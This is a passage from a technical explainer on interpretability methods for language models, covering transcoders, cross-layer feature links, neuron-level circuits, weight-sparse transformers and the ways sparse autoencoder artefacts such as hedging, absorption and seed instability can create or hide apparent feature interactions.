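It failed for a feature that fires on the ending of words like "don't". On one example, attention's total contribution was only 0.34 according to the scores, but replacing the attention output with that from another prompt changed the feature's activation by 1.12.

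Readable results were not always reliable. For a feature that fires on "it is", holding the normalisation step fixed put "is" at the top of the token list, as expected. Including normalisation in the gradient produced mostly meaningless tokens, but this version predicted the effects of ablations well, while the readable version didn't predict them at all.

In the two-layer model, the researchers examined a feature for the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary. They hoped to trace it to a handful of first-layer features, but no small group stood out. Of the 16,384 features, 512 (about 3%) had scores more than two standard deviations above the mean, close to the 2.3% expected from a normal distribution. The expected token also ranked only 159th on the direct path from the embedding.

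The gradients varied a lot between inputs. For the same feature at 48 inputs, the average similarity between gradient directions (where 1 means identical) was 0.70 among the half of the inputs that activated the feature most, but only 0.11 between the two halves. Linearization is therefore most useful near inputs that strongly activate the feature, and less useful for understanding why it is off elsewhere.

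A steering test showed the same non-linearity. The researchers added the gradient direction for the "don't" feature to the MLP's input on different words. This raised the feature's reading by 2.9 on "testing" and by 6.1 on "dont". If the MLP were linear, the two increases would have been equal.

### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

The transcoders of the previous section avoid the changing gradient by replacing the MLP altogether. Their training minimises

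$$\text{loss} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and the second term is the usual sparsity penalty. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, then split the direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature $i$ to the reading of a later one $f$ into two factors:

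$$z_i \,\times\, (d_i \cdot e_f)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the text, but the connection $d_i \cdot e_f$ comes only from the weights. For example, we can find out which surnames activate a feature by reading all its connections at once instead of testing prompts one by one.

The connections alone still don't show whether a feature computes an AND. Like a stacked SAE feature, a transcoder feature is a threshold unit, so whether it needs both star and coffee to activate, or only one, also depends on its threshold and how strong its inputs usually are.

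Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn about features from the connections alone, without looking at the text that activates them. They traced one feature in GPT-2 Small to inputs for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations. The text that activated the feature most strongly confirmed the guess. In a blind comparison, transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as SAE features, with a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

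They also compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 37. They kept only the features or neurons in one MLP that varied most across such prompts. The features did better than the neurons when they kept fewer than 24, but adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original MLP.

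The disadvantage for tracing is that the transcoder replaces the original neurons. A connection describes the transcoder, and the MLP may compute the same output in another way. Shabalin and Piotrowski found low similarity between the responses of transcoders and MLPs, which is a reason to worry about this.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) keep the original MLP and train one SAE on its input and another on its output. They penalise the derivatives of the active output features with respect to the active input features, which encourages each output feature to depend on only a few input features. With 32 active features on each side, each token has only 1,024 of these derivatives. The method made most of them very small with little loss in reconstruction quality. It worked much better on trained models than on copies with random weights, which suggests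 that some of the sparsity comes from the trained model.

Farnik and colleagues also report that the map from input features to output features is approximately linear. This doesn't necessarily rule out products, because star × coffee is linear in star when coffee is fixed. To find products, we would have to change two input features together. We could then measure which neurons produce the joint effect, since the original neurons are still in place.

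### Training features to predict the next layer's features

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) extend the search for readable connections from single MLPs to whole layers. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, they train features at each layer to predict the features at the next one. In the first phase, 64 active features per token predict the next layer's full activation. The second phase allows only 32 and starts at the final layer, where the features learn to reproduce the model's output. Training then moves backwards one layer at a time, and each layer's features learn to predict the next layer's active features.

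The links between features are again products of decoder and encoder directions, collected in a matrix:

$$M_{ji} = e_j^{\text{next}} \cdot d_i$$

Across eight language models, this method concentrated each feature's links more than any of seven other methods did. On GPT-2 Small, a feature's five strongest links made up 50% of its total on average, compared with 35% for crosscoders and 21% for ordinary SAEs.

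Training optimises for closely related predictions, so this partly checks that the optimisation worked. The measure also doesn't correct for the lengths of the encoder directions, so a few very long ones could dominate the links of every feature. A small test gives evidence against this possibility. One language model described 50 features and their strongest successors, and another judged whether each pair of descriptions referred to the same concept. It judged that they did in 72% of cases, compared with 48% for the best-performing alternative in the steering tests and 2% for random pairs.

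The most useful control shows that concentrated links are easy to produce. Kaneko and colleagues trained a direct map from one layer's features to the next, without first turning them back into an activation:

| Method | Share of the five strongest links | Variance predicted in the next layer | Change in the model's output (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation left unchanged | – | 0.323 | 0.208 |
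| Direct map | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
| Sparse-to-Sparse | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.048 |

The direct map had by far the most concentrated links, but it predicted the next layer no better than assuming the activation stayed the same. A clean diagram of connections between features can therefore describe the model poorly.

Kaneko and colleagues also followed features through several layers of GPT-2 Large. A feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", had a clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17. In other chains, one feature split into two, or two merged into one. The new features also steered the model better than all the alternatives in 15 of 16 comparisons on sentiment and truthful answers.

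The links connect single features, so they have the same ambiguity as a transcoder's connections. When two features merge, the successor may need both, or either one may be enough. The links also leave out the original neurons and whatever attention brings in from other tokens, because the prediction uses only the activation at the current token. To find a joint computation, we could use the learned features as start and end points, run the model's own layer between them, and switch the two earlier features on and off.

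## How few neurons are enough

Tracing a unit's contributions and reading a layer's weights both produce a ranked list of neurons. For years, most researchers expected such lists to be too long to be useful, because features seemed to be spread over many neurons.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, searched the small model Pythia-70M for circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts that together produce one behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Fewer than 100 units explained most of the model's performance when they used SAE features, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

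The comparison put neurons at a disadvantage, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because their feature circuits could include an SAE's whole reconstruction error, a vector with hundreds of coordinates, as one unit. They used "neuron" for any single coordinate of a vector inside the model, even where no non-linearity had just acted on it. Removing the errors from the residual stream badly damaged the feature circuits.

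### Faithfulness and completeness

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with MLP neurons measured after the non-linearity. They used four sentence patterns, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". Each pattern had 300 sentence pairs for choosing the circuit and 40 other pairs for testing it. The sentences in a pair differed in whether a noun was singular or plural, which changed the correct verb form. The response $m$ is the model's score for the correct form minus its score for the other form.

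To test a circuit $C$, they replaced the activation of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average and measured the response again. They also did the reverse, averaging the neurons in the circuit and leaving the rest of the model $M$ alone. This gives two measures:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

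Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the response when every neuron is set to its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, despite the name, because nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour.

Both measures are necessary when neurons interact. Suppose that two neurons, A and B, produce a response of 1, that their averages are zero, and that our circuit contains only A:

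| The response needs | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

If a unit computes A OR B, A's circuit seems complete when run alone, but removing it doesn't stop the response because B can still produce it. If the unit computes A AND B, removing A's circuit stops the response, but running that circuit alone doesn't produce it.

### Neurons before the down-projection

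The last step of an MLP, the down-projection, combines its neurons' activations into the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the output. They found a similar factor in Gemma 2 2B.

This might happen because one neuron can write to many output coordinates. For example, a neuron that writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is one entry in the list of activations, but keeping its full effect on the output takes four coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates, and each one mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. The paper's similar explanation is that the non-linearity acts on each activation separately, which gives individual neurons a special role that individual output coordinates don't have.

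This change closed much of the gap to SAE features. A better way of choosing the neurons closed the rest.

### Scoring every neuron at once

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and testing them separately would take one run per neuron. Gradients can estimate every neuron's effect at once. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two sentences of a pair. This took ten backward passes here, where a backward pass is the calculation that produces the gradients. RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass, plus an ordinary run on each sentence.

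RelP holds the attention weights and normalisation lengths fixed, as in the earlier section on tracing. It also fixes the sigmoid inside each Swish function, so that almost every non-linear step becomes multiplication by a constant during the backward pass. Neuron $k$ then gets the score

$$\big(a_k(x) - a_k(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{fixed}}}{\partial a_k}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two sentences and $m_{\text{fixed}}$ is the response computed with the fixed values.

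RelP can give a very different result from an ordinary gradient. At an input of −1.28, Swish outputs −0.28 but has a slope of zero, so an ordinary gradient passes no credit through it. RelP instead multiplies the input by its sigmoid, 0.22, which gives the correct output of −0.28.

The only non-linear step left is the product inside each gated neuron, and RelP applies the half rule described earlier to that product. Without the rule, a path through three MLPs would get 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times its proper credit, which would make early neurons look far too important.

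*RelP*, the paper that introduced the method, compares the method's scores with the effects of replacing activations, using 100 pairs of prompts for the IOI task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for a single ordinary gradient. GPT-2 has no gated neurons, so the half rule doesn't apply and this gain comes from the fixed values. RelP also did better on gated models such as Qwen2 and Gemma 2.

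RelP was clearly better than integrated gradients for choosing individual neurons. But on a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLPs, Arora and colleagues report that RelP and a method that uses an ordinary gradient had the same average error on Llama 3.1, 0.08.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the SAE circuits were no smaller. Arora and colleagues tested the chosen neurons on the original model, with nothing held fixed, so a poor approximation could have made them choose the wrong neurons but could not have inflated those neurons' scores. Neurons also gave the smallest circuits when the method used only one sentence from each pair.

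Many of the highest-scoring neurons make sense for the task. One neuron at the subject fires on plural nouns in several languages. Another, at the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce the verb, fires before forms of "be". Others are mixed, such as one with positive activations on the English word "it" and negative activations on various Russian nouns and pronouns. What this neuron represents depends partly on the sign of its activation.

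The circuit is small partly because its 200 neurons only have to account for what distinguishes singular from plural. Every neuron outside the circuit stays at its average, which preserves much of what the sentences have in common, such as their grammatical pattern. The model needs many more neurons to process the sentence.

The connections between neurons are also much harder to read than the list of neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

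### From Dallas to Austin

The same paper traces a model's answer to a two-step question back to neurons. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers used RelP to find 257 neurons with high scores. They selected 23 that had meaningful descriptions, written by another language model, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital".

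Multiplying the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the "state" group. Suppressing the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

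This looks like a combination, since "Austin" seems to require both "Texas" and "say a capital". But the experiment changed one group at a time. Measuring the interaction $I$ would also require suppressing both together, which should be easy with neurons.

### A task is not a feature

A task circuit contains the neurons that change a particular output in a particular comparison, while a trace is meant to include everything that produces a feature's activation. These results therefore don't imply that a combination unit should also trace back to a few hundred neurons or fewer.

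Suppose 100 neurons each contribute 0.02 to the star feature's activation. If only three of them fire differently between the two sentences of a task, the task circuit needs only those three, and the other 97 can stay at their averages. The circuit is small and faithful, but its neurons supply only 0.06 of the feature's total activation of 2.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. They suggest keeping about 50 neurons per token, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The model's predictions changed less than when transcoders replaced the MLPs, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. So a few neurons per layer can preserve most of what matters for the model's predictions.

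Two-word phrases gave a different result. For each of 1,500 phrases, the test used the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it. The text that activated the feature most strongly was the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases. This almost never happened for neurons, even though they scored 0.988 out of 1 as detectors. In this model, even a combination as simple as a two-word phrase rarely has its own neuron.

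Even a short list of neurons may need to be interpreted as a group. Feucht and colleagues linked addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The 28 neurons respond to numbers in repeating patterns and write into a shared space with only a few dimensions. They represent the sum together, which labeling each neuron separately would miss.

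### The list changes from prompt to prompt

Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over hundreds of similar sentences. A trace of a combination unit usually starts from one token, and the neurons it lists may be quite different for the next token. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured how much circuits vary, using six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

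For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the examples. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they removed a task's own circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. The results with RelP were:

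| Units | Consistency (median) | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent mainly because they contain the same MLPs whatever the task. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but fewer than 5% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recur in at least half of the other examples.

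The low consistency may partly reflect the size of these circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, 10% of the neurons is about 24,000, more than 100 times as many as in the subject-verb circuit. The order of the lowest-scoring ones could be mostly noise. But neurons were much less consistent than components at every size tested, down to 1%. The tasks are also more varied than sentences built from a few patterns.

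Removing the few neurons that do recur lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. Averaged over tasks and models, the difference was about half of the original accuracy. One exception was IOI, where removing the recurring neurons had no effect.

SAE features gave similar results. On Gemma 2 2B, with integrated gradients, consistency averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. Features and neurons were almost equally specific. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons, mostly because of how Li and Subramani selected them. Only about 1,000 to 3,000 features differed between two versions of a prompt, and they took the top 10% of those.

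Recurring units can also leave out features that matter for the answer. On the IOI task, removing the 256 features shared across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The shared features probably represent the sentence pattern, while the features that pick out the name differ from name to name.

A neuron near the top of a single trace may therefore have more to do with that sentence than with the combination. It would be better to trace a unit on many tokens where it is active and note which neurons recur, without assuming that the others are irrelevant. We should also use more than one scoring method, because the neuron circuits from RelP and from integrated gradients on the same task had only 16% of their combined neurons in common.

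### Training a model with few connections

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

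They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks with everything outside the circuit held at its average value. At the same task performance, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 9 connections and includes two neurons in the first MLP. One fires on both single and double opening quotes, and an attention head uses it to find the quote. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and the same head copies its value to the end of the string. The head multiplies its attention to the quote by the value it copies, a joint computation that one can read directly from the weights.

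A second circuit recognises nested lists by averaging the number of opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model made those mistakes, which is good evidence that the circuit describes how the model recognises nested lists.

The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's developers calls this "a terrible cost". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, it is still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

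A sparse model doesn't directly explain how an existing model works. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. Changing the sparse model's representation of the quote type then made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

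### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A circuit can also be small and readable without being what the model uses. A replication on models trained on simple stories, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then applied the same search to a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units.

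The search can succeed this way because it looks for any set of units that gives the right answer when the rest are removed. Normalisation makes this easier. Suppose the correct answer gets a contribution of 1 in a stream of length 10. Normalisation divides this by the length, giving 0.1. If a circuit keeps half of the contribution but shrinks the stream to length 2, the result is 0.25, so the answer looks better supported than before. When the replication held the lengths at their original values, the circuits became much larger.

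In one reply to the post, a commenter suspects that the recent work on neurons has a similar problem, but had not checked. RelP is less likely to have this problem because it scores each neuron separately instead of searching for a set that happens to work. Running it on a nonsense task would be a useful test. The commenter also suggests removing random subsets of the neurons outside a circuit, as well as removing all of them at once. A list of neurons for a combination unit should pass the same test. As long as the listed neurons are intact, the unit's value should stay about the same whichever of the others we remove.

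## When a combination is an artefact of the dictionary

Faults in the first SAE can make two features appear to interact when they don't. Removing neurons can therefore show which of them produce a combination unit's value without showing that the unit corresponds to anything in the model.

### A product or a third feature

Take star and coffee from the toy example, but let each be either off or on at strength 1. The activation still has its extra part, (0, 0, 0.5), whenever both are on. At least three decoders reproduce this without error:

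| Present | Activation | With a product | With a feature for the extra part | With a feature for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| star | (1, 0, 0) | star | star | star |
| coffee | (0, 1, 0) | coffee | coffee | coffee |
| both | (1, 1, 0.5) | star, coffee and their product | star, coffee and the extra part | Starbucks alone |

When feature strengths are only 0 or 1, the product of the star and coffee features is 1 exactly when a feature for the pair would be on. Reconstruction therefore can't distinguish the product from a pair feature, and more text of the same kind wouldn't help.

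Sparsity does favour one of the decoders, but not because of anything the model does. If every decoder direction has length 1, a penalty on the sum of the activations is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 for star, coffee and the extra part, but only $\sqrt{1 + 1 + 0.25} = 1.5$ for a single Starbucks feature. Training an SAE with this penalty therefore favours the Starbucks feature if the dictionary has room for one.

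Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary of this type, no feature is active only when another is. A separate feature for the joint part would break this rule, since it would never fire without star. Dorrell checked the conditions on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features on text that resembled the training data, but did find violations on French, German and computer code. The theorem doesn't cover TopK SAEs, but for SAEs with the usual penalty, the lack of a separate feature for the joint part is no evidence about the model.

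Other evidence can distinguish a product of star and coffee from a separate property. If strengths vary, a product should grow fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, when star and coffee both double. An extra part that stays at 0.5 is not their product, but one that grows to 2 could still be a separate property that happens to follow the same rule. We can also look for the extra part in text where star and coffee are both inactive, such as "the Seattle company". If it appears there, it is a separate property.

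The most informative test is to add only (0, 0, 0.5) to the model's activations. If later layers then behave as though the text had mentioned the company, they use this vector as a separate property. Neurons may still have computed that property from star and coffee, which we can test by removing either one before those neurons fire.

### Missing features

When a dictionary is too small, it mixes properties that have no feature of their own into the features it has. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. In one experiment, they trained an SAE with a single feature on two properties with perpendicular directions. The rarer property appeared in a fifth of the examples that had the common one, and never without it. The feature's direction combined both, giving the rarer property about a quarter as much weight as the common one. This mixture gives a lower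 squared error than a direction for the common property alone.

The same thing can happen to a joint part. Suppose the dictionary has only star and coffee, and that star alone, coffee alone and both together are equally common. If the activations stay at 0 and 1, the decoder with the smallest squared error adds 1/6 to the third coordinate of both directions. The errors in that coordinate change as follows:

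| | Star alone | Coffee alone | Both | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean directions | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tilted directions | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 0.083 |

The squared error has fallen by two thirds, but the interaction is still 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.5, because changing a feature's direction only adds or removes separate effects. The interaction $I$ in the error is therefore a better sign of a joint part than the error's size.

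A feature missing from the dictionary can have the same effect. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature for company names, which the model uses on 80% of tokens with both star and coffee, 10% of tokens with only one of them, and 0% of tokens with neither. The average error in that direction then has an interaction of 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6, and a product term will fit it. Correlation with star and coffee isn't enough to produce an interaction. If the rates were 80% for both, 50% for star alone, 30% for coffee alone and 0% for neither, the interaction would be zero.

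To measure hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and continued training for 250 million tokens. They also gave a copy of each SAE the same extra training without the new features. If the old features had been free of hedging, adding new ones should hardly have moved them. They measured how far the old features' directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the figure for random directions. The movement was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but was above zero at every size tested, up to 65,536.

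Their paired training runs would also be a good way to test products. One copy of an SAE would get product terms, the second would get extra ordinary features with the same total number of weights, and both would train for equally long. For PolySAE on GPT-2 Small, this is a weaker test of the products than it sounds, because the second copy would get only 64 extra features. The two matrices for PolySAE's products have 98,304 weights, and an ordinary feature needs 1,537 (768 for each of its two directions and one constant). If those 64 features did as well as the products, the products would be unnecessary. If they did worse, adding a few hundred more might still close the gap, so several sizes would be worth testing.

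### Features that don't fire when they should

Making the dictionary wider reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied absorption with a spelling task in which Gemma 2 2B has to name a word's first letter. One feature in an SAE for layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for that particular word fired instead.

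The "short" feature had absorbed the letter's direction. Its similarity to that direction was only about a fifth of the main S feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount. On this word, removing it hurt the model's spelling far more than removing any other feature. Once the researchers had taken the letter's direction out of the "short" feature, removing what remained of the feature had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

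Absorption can make a plain sum look like an interaction. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the word "short" adds (0, 1), so the activation on "short" is (1, 1). The SAE represents this activation with a single "short" feature in the direction (1, 1). An experimenter switches the S feature and the "short" feature on and off and checks whether the model answers "S". It does with either feature or both, which gives $I$ = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The features appear to interact because both contain the "starts with S" direction. Switching both on also gives that direction twice its normal strength, which may never happen on real text.

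Absorption can also hide a real combination. If a Starbucks feature absorbs the star and coffee features, neither of those fires on the company's name, so a search for pairs that fire together will miss the combination.

Comparing a feature's encoder and decoder directions helps to distinguish absorption from hedging. Under absorption, the "short" feature's decoder includes the letter's direction, but its encoder detects only the word. Hedging affects both directions about equally.

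### Features that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its match in the other SAE had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

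Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more stability than Paulo and Belrose. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and compared only the decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the others) and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The smaller dictionaries and looser standard probably explain much of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlap less. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

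Pairs are more fragile than single features because both features have to reappear in a second SAE. If 52% of features are stable, two chosen at random are both stable only 27% of the time. With the 30% overlap in Llama, both would reappear only 9% of the time. The layer of combination units also has its own random seed.

A different seed can also change whether an interaction exists. Suppose a later layer responds with the square of the activation's first coordinate, and that one SAE uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) while another uses (1, 1) and (1, −1):

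| Dictionary | First feature at 1 | Second feature at 1 | Both at 1 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The model is the same in both rows, and both dictionaries can describe every activation in the plane. An interaction appears with only one of them, for the same reason that the rotated features of Ma and colleagues interacted more. The directions in the second row aren't scaled to length 1, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

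This seems to be a realistic problem. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features lie in a smaller region of the activation space. The individual directions change from one SAE to the next, but the region they cover stays roughly the same. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 properties shared a plane. Those 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always did. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature has this cause.

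It therefore makes sense to look for combinations among stable features first. Removing them damaged the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable features. Their descriptions are also closer to what a combination would need, mentioning phrases 32% of the time, compared with 4.1% for unstable features, which more often respond to fragments of words. A dictionary made by pooling the recurring features of several SAEs, then trained briefly, reached almost the usual reconstruction quality.

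Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is stable across runs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders from different runs is still within 1.5% of a geometric baseline. Comparing decoders across runs is therefore most important when training is short, as in Claflin's work.

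### Concepts that follow a curve

Some properties don't fit on a single direction. Suppose a model represents temperature by a number $t$, from 0 for cold to 1 for hot, and stores it as $(1 - t,\; t,\; 2t(1 - t))$:

| Temperature | Activation | Cold | Hot | 2 × cold × hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| mild | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hot | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

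An SAE with a cold feature and a hot feature misses the third coordinate, and a product of the two features supplies it exactly. But the model is storing one quantity along a curve, not combining cold with hot. We could notice this from the activations, because cold and hot always add up to 1, so they never reach full strength together. Before interpreting a product, we should check whether any text strongly activates both features at once.

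Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how SAEs handle such shapes. They mixed known curves and surfaces in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 features. A small group of features covered each shape best when about four features were active at a time. With fewer or more, the SAE may shatter a shape into separate pieces with a feature for each, or dilute it, so that many features overlap along the shape and no small group accounts for the whole.

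*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the same study by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, reports that dilution occurs in real models. On a temperature curve, for example, a feature for cold weather fires at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other. The researchers recover whole shapes by grouping features according to how their firing patterns depend on one another. A stacked SAE looks for similar patterns, so some of its units may describe the shape of one concept instead of a combination of several.

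### What is in the reconstruction error

Researchers often look for joint effects in the reconstruction error, which does seem to affect the model's predictions. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee found that this error disturbs predictions more than random errors of the same size in every layer of GPT-2 Small, and that shrunken activations weren't the cause.

But random errors may be the wrong comparison. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, who instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations and found that the gap disappeared. The model's activations probably rarely vary along a completely random direction, so later layers may hardly respond to it. Gurnee's result therefore doesn't show that the error contains anything special,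 such as combinations. The same caution applies to Claflin's ratios, which use Gurnee's baseline.

Engels and colleagues could linearly predict between 15% and 72% of the error's variance from the activation, depending on the SAE. The joint part of a combination can fall in this linear part of the error, so splitting the error into linear and non-linear parts can't separate joint parts from missing features. In the toy example, the joint part (0, 0, 0.5) is the activation's third coordinate, so a linear function of the activation predicts it perfectly. It is non-linear only as a function of the star and coffee features.

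A wider dictionary doesn't seem to remove the non-linear part. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 models, it stayed roughly constant as the number of features grew, with the number of active features held fixed. It also looks less like a sum of undiscovered features than the linear part does. A new SAE trained on it left more of the variance unexplained than one trained on the linear part (59% compared with 54%), and its features were slightly less interpretable.

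Poorly chosen activations don't explain the non-linear part of the error either. When Engels and colleagues kept the decoder but chose the activations with a better method, the total error fell by 3% to 5% and the non-linear part hardly changed. For one SAE, they could predict half of the non-linear part with a linear function of the SAE's reconstruction, though they warn that this follows partly from how the non-linear part is defined. That half is a weighted sum of features, with no interaction between them, so at most the other half could consist of products.

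Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, looked for combinations directly in the SAE error, which they suspected might hold logical combinations of features that are too rare for the SAE to learn. They used statements by "Alice" or "Bob" about cities, some true and some false, some with the word "not". They trained linear probes to detect XOR combinations, such as whether exactly one of "Alice" and "true" applies. An XOR has the values 0, 1, 1 and 0, so its interaction is −2, and no weighted sum of the two properties can produce it. If a linear probe can detect it, the activation must contain something beyond the two separate directions.

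The probes could detect these combinations, and were more accurate on the SAE's error than on its reconstruction. But the same was true for the three basic properties, which suggested a problem with the method. In later tests on other data sets, a better way of training the probes raised accuracy everywhere and removed the error's advantage over the full activation. Hua concluded that the training settings had probably caused the earlier result. The probes had also been very accurate on the reconstruction, so an ordinary SAE may already preserve much of the information about such combinations.

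Like Marks and colleagues, the same team found that a subject-verb agreement circuit fails without the residual stream's errors. Restoring a small group of features in later layers fully repaired the circuit. The team suspects that the errors contain features that the model builds up over several layers, but they didn't manage to test this. If they are right, some of the error consists of unfinished features rather than combinations.

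### Can activations alone settle the question?

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that these problems have a common cause. SAEs find features that describe a layer's activations efficiently, but these may not be the features the model computes with. Activations contain patterns from the text, including some the model never uses, and one layer's activations don't show what later layers use.

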